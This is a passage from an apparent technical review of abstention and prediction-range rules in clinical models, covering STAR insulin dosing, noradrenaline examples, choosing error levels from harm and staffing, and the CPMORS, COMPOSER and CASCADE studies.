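In an invented example, a patient's glucose is 7.2 mmol/L and the nurse would like to wait three hours before the next reading. At 3 units of insulin an hour, the predicted range is 4.0 to 7.3. An overlap rule that tested only this dose would abstain. STAR also tests 2 units an hour, which gives a range of 4.5 to 7.7, and recommends that dose. It could also offer 3 units an hour with a reading after one hour, when the range might be 5.4 to 7.0 because glucose has had less time to fall.

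STAR can therefore change the insulin, the feed or the time to the next reading. Where possible, it raises insulin before cutting feed. But above about 6 to 8 units an hour, extra insulin does little to lower glucose, so highly resistant patients need less feed for a while.

A team could adjust noradrenaline similarly. In the running example, cutting the dose by 0.05 µg/kg/min lowers the predicted MAP from 76 to 70, and the interval of 58 to 82 extends below the limit of 60. A cut of 0.03 would lower the predicted MAP to 72.4. With the same standard deviation of 6, the interval would be about 61 to 84, so the model could recommend the smaller cut. The team would still have to check that coverage holds for whichever dose the search finds.

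Sometimes no combination fits, and the response depends on why. The most common reason is probably that the patient is too insulin-resistant for any permitted dose to bring glucose down to the target. In the pilot, if STAR couldn't place the lower end of the predicted range at 4.4 mmol/L for a two- or three-hour interval, it accepted a higher value. The patient's glucose then stayed higher than intended, but the 5% limit still held. If glucose was above 7.5 mmol/L, STAR aimed to lower it by 15% (from 12 to 10.2, for example) and required another reading within an hour.

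STAR also responds to failed forecasts. In the pilot, if a reading was more than 1 mmol/L below the lower end of the range STAR had predicted, it stopped any background insulin infusion and allowed no more than an hour before the next reading. This is a useful safeguard for any system that predicts ranges, because a bad miss suggests the model is wrong about the patient, and the next range may be wrong too.

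The remaining possibility is that glucose falls below 4.4 even with no insulin. None of the four special cases that Evans and colleagues define covers this, so the team has to write down a response in advance, such as giving glucose, measuring again soon and calling a doctor.

Zero insulin is one of the doses STAR tests. One patient in the pilot became so sensitive to insulin halfway through that STAR recommended none, and their glucose stayed in the target band for more than 50 hours. This was a recommendation rather than an abstention because a predicted range supported the zero dose.

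Adjusting the dose instead of abstaining still gives the nurse a recommendation, but it hides the model's uncertainty. When prediction intervals widen, STAR recommends less insulin and glucose runs higher, but the nurse sees an ordinary recommendation rather than more frequent abstentions. This is tolerable for insulin because moderately high glucose usually does harm more slowly than very low glucose. It would be less tolerable for a treatment where giving too little is as dangerous as giving too much.

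### Measuring glucose less often

STAR normally requires 11 or 12 glucose readings a day, more than many units can manage. In *Risk and reward*, Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues (2020) simulated the effect of raising the maximum interval between readings from three hours to four, five or six. They used 681 treatment episodes from Christchurch and Gyula, covering about 59,000 hours. They calculated each patient's insulin sensitivity hour by hour from the records, then simulated how glucose would have responded to the doses STAR chose. They built the forecasting model on 80% of the patients and tested it on the other 20%, rotating the groups until they had tested it on everyone.

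Records show only the outcome of the dose given, but simulating these virtual patients gives estimates for other doses. The method assumes that each patient's insulin sensitivity would have followed the same course under those doses. This can't be exactly true, because the sensitivity estimate also includes the effects of sensor errors and of anything the metabolic model leaves out.

The table compares the shortest and longest maximum intervals. In the upper-limit version, STAR also had to keep the upper end of the predicted range at or below 8.5 mmol/L. Severe hypoglycaemia means glucose below 2.2 mmol/L.

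| Simulated result | Standard, 3 hours | Standard, 6 hours | Upper limit, 3 hours | Upper limit, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readings per day | 12 | 8 | 13 | 9 |
| Median insulin (units/hour) | 3.2 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Median feed (% of goal) | 100 | 90 | 95 | 60 |
| Time from 4.4 to 8.0 mmol/L | 83% | 80% | 84% | 85% |
| Time above 8.0 | 15% | 18% | 14% | 14% |
| Time below 4.4 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
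| Patients with severe hypoglycaemia | 14 (2.1%) | 19 (2.8%) | 11 (1.6%) | 15 (2.2%) |

Insulin doses fell because insulin sensitivity can change more in six hours than in three. A wider forecast of sensitivity widens the predicted glucose range, so STAR lowers the dose to keep the bottom of that range above 4.4 mmol/L. Median glucose therefore rose from 6.5 to 6.9 mmol/L in the standard version.

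Yet severe hypoglycaemia became slightly more common despite the smaller doses. The share of time below 2.2 mmol/L doubled from 0.03% to 0.06%, or from about 18 hours to about 36 across all the episodes. One virtual patient became more sensitive to insulin 12 hours into treatment. With three-hour intervals, STAR detected the change at 15 hours and adjusted the treatment, but with six-hour intervals the patient had severe hypoglycaemia by 18 hours. The 5% limit applies to each decision, so it allows an average of up to 0.6 misses a day with 12 decisions and 0.4 with 8. Longer intervals may therefore lead to fewer misses, but each miss can last longer, and glucose can fall further, before anyone notices.

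The difference between 14 and 19 patients is too small to be sure of. With maximum intervals of four and five hours, the numbers were 12 and 18, so the rise wasn't steady. Uyttendaele and colleagues attribute differences of a few patients in the upper-limit results to simulation noise, which may also account for some of the difference here. The explanation for why longer intervals are riskier is more convincing than the patient counts.

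The upper-limit version of STAR kept glucose in the band just as well with six-hour intervals, but mainly by giving patients 60% of their feeding goal instead of 95%. Uyttendaele and colleagues consider this acceptable because guidance on feeding in intensive care varies and some reviews recommend starting at only 25%. Still, a unit that looked only at glucose would miss the reduction in feeding. With a narrower range of acceptable outcomes, a system that abstained would have made fewer recommendations.

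The simulations also assume that nurses take every reading on time. In *Computerized intensive insulin dosing can mitigate hypoglycemia and achieve tight glycemic control*, a study of 4,588 patients whose insulin doses came from a different calculator, late readings contributed to 170 of 254 episodes of severe hypoglycaemia. If a nurse takes a three-hour reading after five hours, STAR's three-hour range does not account for the risk during the extra two hours. A unit should therefore record how late its readings are before it relies on the 5% limit.

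### Why glucose was low less than 5% of the time

STAR allows at most a 5% risk of glucose below 4.4 mmol/L for any one decision. In simulation, glucose was below 4.4 only 1.6% of the time, which could happen even if the predicted ranges were accurate, because many decisions may carry less than the maximum risk. For example, when a patient's glucose is 10 mmol/L and insulin is already near its maximum, the risk may be close to zero. If a third of decisions were exactly at the 5% limit and the rest carried no risk, the average would be about 1.7%.

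The two figures also measure different things. The 5% refers to the predicted outcome of a decision, while the 1.6% is a share of hours, including hours soon after a reading, when glucose has had little time to fall. STAR's longer forecasts are also probably cautious, because STAR calculates the lower end of a three-hour range using a very high insulin sensitivity for each hour, and a patient is less likely to be that sensitive for three hours in a row than for one.

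The gap was smaller in the pilot, where STAR aimed for lower glucose and allowed a 5% risk of a value below 4.0 for one-hour intervals, and 4.2% of readings were below 4.0. With a lower target, the risk limit constrains more dosing decisions, so a figure of 1.6% depends on the target as well as the forecasts. To check the ranges themselves, a team has to count how often glucose falls below the predicted lower end.

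### Forecasts that fit the patient better

An average of 1.6% can also hide a period when the risk is much higher. In *Reducing the impact of insulin sensitivity variability on glycaemic outcomes*, Thomas, Pretty and colleagues (2014) found that median insulin sensitivity rose by 42% between the first and second six hours of treatment and by another 28% over the next six, then levelled off. A dose that suits a patient at first may therefore be too strong several hours later. In simulations of the first 18 hours in intensive care, dosing with STAR's general forecast led to glucose below 4.4 in 5.5% of readings, above STAR's intended limit of 5%.

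They then built a separate forecast using only data from those 18 hours. Its ranges were wider, so STAR gave less insulin, and the share below 4.4 mmol/L fell to 4.4%. Median glucose rose only from 6.3 to 6.5 mmol/L. The improvement may be overstated because they tested the new forecast on the same 287 patients they had used to build it.

Thomas and colleagues estimate that the change could prevent up to 260 mild episodes of hypoglycaemia a year in Christchurch, where STAR patients have about 24,000 readings. But their estimate applies the improvement from the first 18 hours to all five days of a typical treatment. If only 15% of readings fall in the first 18 hours, the number is closer to 40. It may be even lower, since half the Christchurch patients in Stewart and colleagues' nutrition study started STAR more than 17.5 hours after admission.

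The original forecast uses only the patient's current insulin sensitivity. A later version, which Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues (2019) describe in *3D kernel-density stochastic model for more personalized glycaemic control*, also uses the value from an hour earlier to distinguish between steady and changeable patients. They call it three-dimensional because it relates previous, current and future sensitivity. If sensitivity has changed by less than about 20% in the last hour, it will probably stay fairly steady, so the forecast can be narrower.

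For one-hour forecasts, the new ranges contained 90.5% of the true values, compared with 91.4% for the old ones and a target of 90%. The new ranges were narrower 74% of the time, typically by about a quarter, and wider the rest of the time. The extra width went to the patients who needed it, which is the improvement that the earlier example of steady and erratic blood pressures showed was necessary.

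In simulations of 681 episodes, the new forecast raised the median insulin rate from 2.5 to 3.0 units an hour and the share of time that blood glucose was between 4.4 and 6.5 mmol/L from 56% to 61%. Eleven patients had severe hypoglycaemia with each forecast. More accurate ranges thus allowed more treatment without an obvious increase in harm, but 11 cases per simulation are too few to rule out a modest difference.

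### Results in patients

*Safety, efficacy and clinical generalization of the STAR protocol* (Stewart, Pretty and colleagues, 2016) provides the main evidence from real patients. It covers 267 patients in Christchurch and 47 in Gyula. The Gyula patients were sicker, partly because the unit had only one STAR tablet and tended to use it for the most severely ill. Glucose was between 4.4 and 8.0 mmol/L for 83% of the time in Christchurch and 86% in Gyula, and below 4.4 mmol/L for 1.4% of the time in Christchurch and 1.9% in Gyula.

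These figures are encouragingly close to the simulated ones, but the simulations partly used records from the same two units. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence of how STAR would perform in a new hospital.

Four patients in Christchurch and two in Gyula had severe hypoglycaemia. Each time, glucose fell outside the predicted range, and insulin sensitivity was around the 99th percentile of the model's predicted distribution. The 5% rule limits how often this happens but not how far glucose falls. Two of the severe events in Christchurch occurred when staff had fixed the feed above the recommended goal. More feed requires more insulin, and a large insulin dose magnifies the effect of a sudden change in sensitivity.

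A comparison with SPRINT, the paper protocol that Christchurch used before STAR, also shows that time just below the limit is a poor guide to the number of severe events. Glucose was below 4.4 for 7.4% of the time with SPRINT, about five times as much as with STAR. But only one of 292 SPRINT patients had severe hypoglycaemia, compared with four of 267 on STAR, a difference that could easily be due to chance. SPRINT also aimed for lower glucose and treated less severely ill patients, so the comparison can't show which protocol is safer.

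Stewart and colleagues excluded 19 episodes in which patients received more than 120% of their feeding goal. Most of these occurred because nurses had fixed the feeding rate. Excluding them makes the results a fairer test of STAR as designed, but they matter to a hospital deciding whether to adopt it, because nurses will sometimes fix the rate in practice. In the analysed episodes, nurses followed 99.5% of the insulin recommendations.

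Christchurch later adopted the three-dimensional forecast. *Improved risk-based glycemic control for critically ill patients* (Uyttendaele, Knopp and colleagues, 2020), a conference abstract, reports no severe hypoglycaemia in the first 200 episodes, and glucose below 4.4 for 0.3% of the time. With no events in 200 episodes, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. The earlier version had four affected patients in 336 episodes, or about 1.2%, so the new result doesn't yet show that severe events have become rarer.

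All these clinical studies come from the team that developed STAR, and none randomly assigned patients to STAR or another method. Stewart and colleagues say they can't attribute patients' outcomes to how STAR controlled glucose.

### Trials of tight glucose control

Researchers have mostly used randomised trials to study a different question, which is how low glucose should be. In a 2001 trial, patients did better with tight control, which keeps glucose near normal fasting levels. Later trials, including NICE-SUGAR, did not repeat this result, and many of their patients had hypoglycaemia. STAR's developers argue that those trials tested poor dosing protocols, and that tight control might still help if a computer made it safe.

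*Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* supports one part of that argument. It describes LOGIC-2, a trial that randomly assigned 1,550 patients to insulin dosing by a computer algorithm, LOGIC-Insulin, or by trained nurses. The algorithm kept glucose closer to the target. Its median score on an index that penalises deviations in either direction was 10.8, compared with 17.1 for the nurses. Average glucose was also slightly lower with the algorithm, at about 6.2 mmol/L compared with 6.6.

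The TGC-fast trial then used the same software to test tight control. According to its protocol, *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, staff in the tight-control group aimed for 4.4 to 6.1 mmol/L, and the software advised them on insulin and when to take the next reading. In the results, published in 2023, tight control did not shorten intensive care stays or reduce deaths. This weakens the developers' argument, since poor dosing software is no longer an obvious explanation for the lack of benefit.

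None of this shows whether the 5% rule works, because LOGIC-Insulin is a different algorithm and a trial comparing two glucose targets can't isolate the effect of checking a predicted range. To test the rule, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients to dosing with or without the range check and use the same glucose target for both groups.

How much the rule matters also depends on the glucose target. *Threshold of hyperglycaemia associated with mortality in critically ill patients*, an observational study, followed American Diabetes Association guidance and aimed for 7.8 to 10.0 mmol/L, almost entirely above STAR's band. With that target, few predicted ranges would reach down to 4.4 mmol/L, so the check would seldom change a dose. In a unit that adopts the higher target, most of the safety may come from the target itself.

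### A glucose model that defers

*Trustworthy Glucose Forecasting with Physiology-Constrained Neural Dynamics*, by Maqsood, Sarwar and colleagues, describes a forecasting model for people with type 1 diabetes who wear a continuous glucose sensor. The model predicts glucose 30 and 60 minutes ahead from the previous six hours of readings and records of insulin, meals and activity. A conformal method turns each forecast into a range. Because the model has no dose to reduce, it defers when the range is too wide or indicates possible hypoglycaemia.

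With a coverage target of 90%, the ranges contained 90.5% to 91.5% of the true values and were 18 to 20 mg/dL (about 1 mmol/L) wide. The model deferred in 5% to 6% of cases. The data contain a reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, so if the model made a forecast after each one, it would defer about 14 to 17 times a day for each person, probably in clusters when glucose was low or changing fast.

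These results come from two small datasets of people outside hospital. One had 24 young adults, with only four held back for testing, and the other had 12 adults. Insulin sensitivity can change much faster in critically ill patients, so neither the width of the ranges nor the deferral rate is likely to be the same in intensive care.

As with the overlap rule, if the system defers without giving a reason, the person can't tell whether the range is too wide or too low. If it is too wide, they may need to check the sensor or take a fingerprick reading. If the whole range is below 3.9 mmol/L, Maqsood and colleagues' threshold for hypoglycaemia, they probably need sugar. STAR can respond to a low range itself by recommending less insulin or more feed.

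## Choosing how often the model abstains

STAR allows a 5% predicted risk of low glucose for each decision, but a team can use the overlap rule with any error level α. A smaller α means more abstentions and fewer harmful recommendations. To choose α, the team needs to know how much harm the extra abstentions prevent and what happens to the patients for whom the model abstains.

### The harm curve for 1,000 proposals

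In this invented example, a model assesses 1,000 proposals to lower the noradrenaline dose, each for a different patient. The predicted MAP is 66 mmHg for 200 patients, 70 for 300, 75 for 300 and 80 for 200. Actual pressures vary around each prediction with a standard deviation of 6 mmHg, and values below 60 are dangerous. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance of a dangerously low pressure is 15.9% for a patient predicted at 66, 4.8% at 70, 0.6% at 75 and 0.04% at 80. With a one-sided interval, the model recommends the lower dose only when this chance is at most α.

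| One-sided α | Lowest predicted MAP that passes | Recommendations | Dangerous falls after a recommendation | Falls per recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65.0 | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |
| 10% | 67.7 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% |
| 2.5% | 71.8 | 500 | 2 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 78.5 | 200 | 0.1 | 0.04% |

Plotting the last column against the recommendation rate gives the harm curve, known as a risk-coverage curve in the selective prediction literature. The model always recommends at the right-hand end of the curve and abstains more often further left. The first 200 abstentions prevent about 32 falls after a recommendation, the next 300 prevent about 14, and the 300 after that prevent about 2. All the rates on the curve are well below the guaranteed bound of α divided by the recommendation rate, because the example assumes that the model's risk estimate for each patient is exact.

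A useful abstention rule has to do better than abstaining at random. If the model withheld half of its 1,000 recommendations at random, the number of falls after a recommendation would drop from 48 to 24, but the rate per recommendation would still be 4.8% and the curve would be flat. The overlap rule also makes 500 recommendations when α is 2.5%, but only about 2 of them end in a fall. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) similarly points out that when language models answer questions, withholding answers at random lowers the error rate without improving any decision. Abstention rules should therefore be compared at the same recommendation rate.

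Published curves don't all use the same vertical axis. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes selective risk, which divides errors by accepted cases, from generalised risk, which divides them by all cases. When α is 10% in the example, selective risk is 2.0% (16 in 800) and generalised risk is 1.6% (16 in 1,000). Traub and colleagues prefer generalised risk for comparing whole systems, because averaging selective risk along the curve gives too much weight to errors in the cases the model ranks safest. With 1,000 cases, an error in the case ranked safest adds nearly 11 times as much to that average as an error in the case ranked 500th. With generalised risk, it adds about twice as much.

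The left-hand end of a measured curve is also the least certain. A team that observed no falls after 200 recommendations could not rule out a true rate of 1.5%, which is more than 30 times the 0.04% in the table. A team that uses the curve to pick α should draw it from patients it will not use for calibration, because the conformal guarantee assumes that nobody chose α by looking at the calibration outcomes.

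### Counting harm after an abstention

Neither kind of risk includes the patients for whom the model abstained. A clinician still has to choose a dose for these patients, some of whom will also have a dangerous fall. The next table adds those falls, assuming that they follow either 2% or 8% of clinicians' decisions after an abstention.

| One-sided α | Abstentions | Falls after a recommendation | Total falls, clinician rate 2% | Total falls, clinician rate 8% |
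|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 10% | 200 | 16 | 20 | 32 |
| 2.5% | 500 | 2 | 12 | 42 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 0.1 | 16 | 64 |

Total harm is lowest at α = 2.5% when the clinician rate is 2%, and at α = 10% when the rate is 8%. At the 8% rate, the strictest rule leads to the most total harm, even though its own recommendations almost never end in harm.

Reducing α from 10% to 2.5% hands the 300 patients predicted at 70 to the clinicians. About 14 of them would have a dangerous fall if the clinicians followed the model's recommendation. If the clinicians decided alone, 6 would have one if their rate were 2%, and 24 if it were 8%. Handing over a group prevents dangerous falls only if the recommendation is riskier for that group than the clinicians' own decision.

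The team must therefore measure the clinicians' rate among the patients in question. The rate may be 2% across the whole unit but much higher in the hardest cases. If it is 12% among the patients predicted at 66, abstaining for them prevents about 8 falls, not the 28 calculated from the unit-wide rate. The team should also measure the rate with the system running, because abstaining can change what clinicians do. In an experiment with simulated patients, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that abstaining made clinicians more likely to leave a condition untreated.

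The clinicians' rate may also rise with the number of abstentions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulated people whose accuracy improves briefly as they warm up and then declines with each further case. In one curve, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and falls towards 70%. The tasks were image classification and the curves were assumed, so the numbers don't apply to an intensive care unit, but the shape is plausible. If the clinicians' rate is 2% with 200 abstentions, 5% with 500 and 8% with 800, the totals are 20, 27 and 64 falls. The best α then moves from 2.5% back to 10%, because the extra abstentions also make decisions worse for the first 200 patients.

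These totals count only the harm from low pressure, so they are biased towards abstaining. When the model abstains, the easiest response is to leave the dose as it is. In the running example, predicted MAP is 6 mmHg higher on the present dose than on the lower one. For a patient predicted to have a MAP of 70 mmHg on the lower dose, staying on the present dose reduces the risk of low pressure from 4.8% to 0.4%. If staff always left the dose unchanged after an abstention, a model that never recommended lowering it would have the fewest falls in pressure. A team therefore has to add the harm from too much noradrenaline to these totals.

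### What an abstention costs

Most abstentions withhold advice that would have done no harm. Among the 200 patients predicted at 66, about 168 would have tolerated the lower dose and 32 would not, so the model withholds about five harmless reductions for each fall it might prevent. The ratio is 20 to 1 for patients predicted at 70 and 160 to 1 for those predicted at 75. If each of these patients waits two hours for a clinician to lower the dose, the last group receives 320 patient-hours of unnecessary noradrenaline for each fall prevented.

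Each abstention also takes up a clinician's time. Without the model, staff would make all 1,000 decisions themselves, so abstaining doesn't create work compared with having no system. But it becomes a burden if the unit has planned its shifts expecting the model to handle most decisions, or if an abstention requires a doctor to make a choice that a nurse would otherwise have made.

The model also helps least with the hardest decisions. When α is 0.1%, it recommends a dose only for patients whose predicted value is 80, and most nurses would lower the dose for those patients without being told.

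A system that rarely gives advice may also fall out of use. If it abstains on 80% of decisions, a nurse who consults it 20 times a day gets about four answers, and may stop consulting it after a week. This probably matters more for a tool that staff have to open themselves than for one that interrupts them. COMPOSER, a sepsis alert described below, sent each nurse an average of 1.65 alerts a month, and staff closed only 5.9% of them without responding.

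### Setting α from relative costs

To apply Chow's rule, which compares the expected loss from answering with the loss from abstaining, give a dangerous fall a loss of 1. Let p be the patient's risk of a fall if the clinician follows the recommendation, c the risk if the clinician decides alone, and d the cost of the delay and the clinician's time, measured as a fraction of a fall. The model should recommend the lower dose when

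p < c + d

so the team should set α to c + d. In the table of total falls, d was zero, which is why the best α was close to the clinicians' own rate.

Clinicians may find d easier to estimate if the team asks how many abstentions they would accept to prevent one fall. If they say 100, d is 1%. With c at 2%, α is then 3%, and the model abstains for the patients predicted at 70, whose risk is 4.8%. If they say 30, d is 3.3% and α is 5.3%, so the model recommends the lower dose for the same patients. The team should ask several clinicians and someone who can speak for patients, then check whether the differences in their answers change which patients get a recommendation.

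Some teams will not be able to agree on a penalty for abstaining. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) compares three ways of stating the problem: assign a penalty to abstention, set a maximum error rate among accepted cases and accept as many as possible, or set a minimum share of accepted cases and make as few errors as possible. The paper proves that the best solution to each is to accept every case whose risk is below a threshold. A team can therefore start with whichever of the three numbers it can defend and work out the other two.

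A maximum error rate needs care because it limits only the average risk. Suppose the unit allows falls after at most 1% of recommendations. The 500 patients predicted at 75 or 80 have an average risk of only 0.4%, which leaves room for about 80 of the 300 patients predicted at 70. Franc and colleagues' solution would choose among those 300 at random, accepting each with a probability of about 27%. Few clinicians would accept a random choice, though ties are rare when predicted risks vary continuously. More seriously, the chosen patients would have a 4.8% risk under a policy described as 1%, because the safer patients bring the average down. Limiting each patient's risk instead of the average avoids this.

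### Setting α from available staff

A unit can also start from the number of abstentions its staff can handle. Suppose ten patients are on noradrenaline and each needs 20 decisions a day, or 200 in total. If the cases are like those in the example, the model will abstain 40 times a day when α is 10%, 100 times when it is 2.5% and 160 times when it is 0.1%. If each abstention takes a doctor six minutes, that adds up to 4, 10 or 16 hours a day. A unit that can spare five hours can handle 50 abstentions, so it needs a recommendation rate of at least 75%. Of the three settings, only an α of 10% achieves this.

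If the unit's cost calculation gave an α of 2.5%, the model will abstain more often than the staff rota can cover. Raising α to 10% would fix this, but the model would then recommend the lower dose for 300 patients in whom the unit has judged it too risky. Finding more staff time or using the model for fewer patients would be safer.

Daily averages also hide busy periods. Forty abstentions a day is fewer than two an hour, but if six arrive together after a ward round, the last patient waits half an hour before the doctor starts on their case. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a language model that can answer a question itself or send it to a queue of human experts. The best policy sends a question to the experts only when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the full loss from review, including the longer wait for everyone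 behind it. In one version of the analysis, if no further questions arrive, adding a question to a queue of nine causes ten times as much loss from waiting as adding it to an empty queue. As the queue grows, the system therefore answers questions that it would have sent for review when the queue was shorter.

That is dangerous for a treatment rule, though it may be sensible for routine questions. A patient would receive a riskier recommendation because the doctors were busy, just when nobody was free to notice a fall in pressure. In Saketos and colleagues' model, the system must answer every question itself once the queue is full. They also assume that the experts are always right, and they tested the method on mathematics and medical exam questions. A unit could use a lower α on well-staffed shifts, but it should fix the highest permitted value in advance and keep to it however long the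 queue gets.

### How quickly stricter levels widen the intervals

In the invented example, errors follow a normal distribution, so raising the coverage level widens the intervals fairly slowly. Going from 80% to 95% coverage makes a two-sided interval about 1.5 times as wide. With real errors, the interval can widen much more.

*CASCADE Conformal Prediction* (Diaz-Rincon, Liang and colleagues, 2026) predicts medication changes for hospital patients with Parkinson's disease, using data from 631 admissions in Florida. One model estimates whether a patient's medication needs to change, and another estimates by how much. CASCADE widens the interval for the size of the change when the first model's estimate leaves doubt about whether any change is needed.

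| α | Interval coverage | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70.0% | 0.068 |
| 0.20 | 80.1% | 0.148 |
| 0.10 | 90.9% | 0.260 |
| 0.05 | 95.4% | 0.444 |

The widths appear to be fractions of the current dose. If so, an interval of average width around a predicted 20% increase would run from about 13% to 27% when α is 0.20, and from a 2% reduction to a 42% increase when α is 0.05. Diaz-Rincon and colleagues consider the intervals at 0.05 too wide to guide precise dosing and chose 0.20.

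A setting that controls how strongly uncertainty stretches the intervals also varied, so not all of the widening comes from α. But that setting was the same at α = 0.20 and α = 0.05, and the width still tripled. If the blood pressure intervals also tripled, the 95% interval would extend 23 mmHg below the prediction, and a patient would need a predicted MAP of at least 83 mmHg to get a recommendation. None of the 1,000 patients in the example would qualify, compared with 500 under the normal distribution. A team should therefore measure the recommendation rate at several error levels on its own data before promising a strict error level.

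The table may also make the method look better than it is, because it covers only patients whose medication changed. When Diaz-Rincon and colleagues tested the method on patients the model itself had selected as needing a change, which is how a hospital would use it, the average interval width at about 80% coverage was 0.684, more than four times the figure in the table. CASCADE predicts the change in dose that clinicians made, not the dose's effect on the patient. It can't yet abstain, but its developers plan to add that.

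### Predicting death from sepsis: CPMORS

The best intensive care figures on how often a model abstains come from systems that predict patient outcomes. These systems don't recommend treatments, so an error in them produces a wrong forecast rather than a harmful dose.

*Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes CPMORS, a model that uses data from the first day in intensive care to predict whether a patient with sepsis will die in hospital. Its conformal method gives each patient a prediction of survival, death or both. When the model can't rule out either outcome, it predicts both and flags the patient for a clinician to review. Yang and colleagues developed CPMORS on 16,746 patients from a Boston hospital and tested it on 4,187 others from the same hospital and 10,362 from a database covering many American hospitals.

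The table shows their results at four confidence levels. The rates among unflagged patients are calculated from their counts.

| Confidence level | Boston: flagged | Boston: errors among all | Boston: errors among unflagged | Other hospitals: flagged | Other hospitals: errors among all | Other hospitals: errors among unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 17.1% | 14.6% | 17.6% | 23.1% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
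| 90% | 29.4% | 10.5% | 14.8% | 38.6% | 11.8% | 19.2% |
| 95% | 49.5% | 5.0% | 9.9% | 62.7% | 5.2% | 14.0% |
| 99.9% | 74.8% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 86.9% | 0.9% | 6.9% |

The last row may contain a misprint, since error rates of about 1% suggest a confidence level of 99%. Either way, the model had to flag three quarters of the Boston patients to reduce the error rate among the rest to 4.2%.

At the same 90% setting, the flagged share was 29.4% in Boston and 38.6% elsewhere. A hospital that based its staffing on the Boston figure would have about a third more reviews than it expected. Yang and colleagues warn against overloading clinicians and suggest collecting weekly or monthly figures on uncertain predictions to help choose the confidence level.

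The reported error rate for CPMORS at the other hospitals was 11.8%, compared with 43.8% for the same model without conformal prediction. These rates are not directly comparable because the 11.8% (1,221 errors among 10,362 patients) counts each of the 4,004 flagged patients as no error. Among the 6,358 patients who received a definite prediction, the error rate was 19.2%.

The 43.8% error rate is also unusually high because Yang and colleagues set the comparison model's threshold so that it would wrongly predict survival for the same share of the patients who died, 12.7%. To achieve this without abstaining, the model had to predict death for half of the survivors. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be useless, yet it would have been wrong for only 17% of patients, so the 43.8% provides little evidence about the benefit of abstaining.

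A definite prediction of death was also less reliable than "90% confidence" suggests. At the other hospitals, CPMORS predicted only death for 1,849 patients, and 997 of them (54%) survived. When it predicted only survival, 5% died. The method limits errors separately among patients who die and patients who survive. Survivors are far more numerous, so a 12% error rate among them produces more false predictions of death than correct ones.

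Among survivors at the other hospitals, flagged patients stayed in intensive care for a median of 78 hours, compared with 55 for unflagged patients, and were slightly more likely to develop a new kidney injury (24.0% compared with 20.4%). These differences suggest that the model abstains on sicker patients. Yang and colleagues take them as proof that clinicians should review flagged patients, but nobody reviewed these patients in the study, so the results don't show that a review would have helped.

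### Sepsis alerts that can be indeterminate: COMPOSER

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents COMPOSER, a model that uses hourly data to predict whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next two days. COMPOSER labels an hour "indeterminate" when the patient's data look unlike its reference examples of both septic and non-septic patients. Because this is novelty rejection, COMPOSER's abstention rates don't show how often an overlap rule would abstain.

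In intensive care, COMPOSER labelled 24.6% to 27.8% of non-septic hours indeterminate, but only 12.4% to 13.9% of septic hours. In emergency departments, it did so for 13.6% to 16.1% of non-septic hours and 6.5% to 9.9% of septic hours. The difference is partly deliberate, because Shashikumar and colleagues chose reference examples that favoured catching sepsis over avoiding false alarms. A single abstention rate would not have shown this difference, so a team should report the rate separately for the patients who most need help.

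Abstaining is also less harmful when the model makes repeated predictions. COMPOSER abstained on roughly one septic hour in eight in intensive care, but across the groups studied, a median of only 1.1% of septic patients had every septic hour rejected. For the others, it could still raise an alert at another hour. Similarly, a vasopressor model that abstains at 9:00 and recommends a dose at 10:00 delays its recommendation by an hour, so a team should measure how long abstentions last as well as how many there are.

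In the intensive care units of an outside hospital, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour, compared with 0.296 for a simpler neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that is about one false alarm an hour instead of six. Shashikumar and colleagues attribute the reduction to the indeterminate label, but the simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's other components. They add that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result differently from a low risk score.

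In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared patients with sepsis before (5,065) and after (1,152) two San Diego emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. In-hospital mortality afterwards was 9.5%. A statistical model of earlier trends predicted 11.4% without COMPOSER, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 lives.

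Much of that difference depends on the statistical model. Observed mortality was 10.3% before COMPOSER was introduced and fell by only 0.8 points afterwards. The rest of the difference comes from the model's prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The study was not randomised, no department went without COMPOSER during the same months, and the fall was significant at only one of the two sites.

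Even if COMPOSER did save lives, the study can't show that abstaining contributed. The departments introduced the predictions, the alerts to nurses and the indeterminate label together, and nurses responded to more than half of the alerts by saying they would notify a doctor immediately. To isolate the effect of abstaining, a hospital would have to randomise patients or shifts between two versions of the same alert, one that can return "indeterminate" and one that always gives a risk score.

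## Testing the rule and finding where it fails

Developers can test a model that predicts death, such as CPMORS, by running it on old records and counting its errors, because its predictions had no effect on whether the patients died. This doesn't work for a model that recommends treatment, because the records show only what happened after the dose the clinician gave. If the model recommends lowering the noradrenaline dose and the nurse leaves it unchanged, a MAP of 77 mmHg an hour later is the result of the nurse's decision and doesn't show whether the lower dose would have worked.

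*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) is a reply to critics by the AI Clinician's developers. It accepts that the records support little inference when the model and the clinicians chose different treatments, whichever was right.

### Off-policy evaluation

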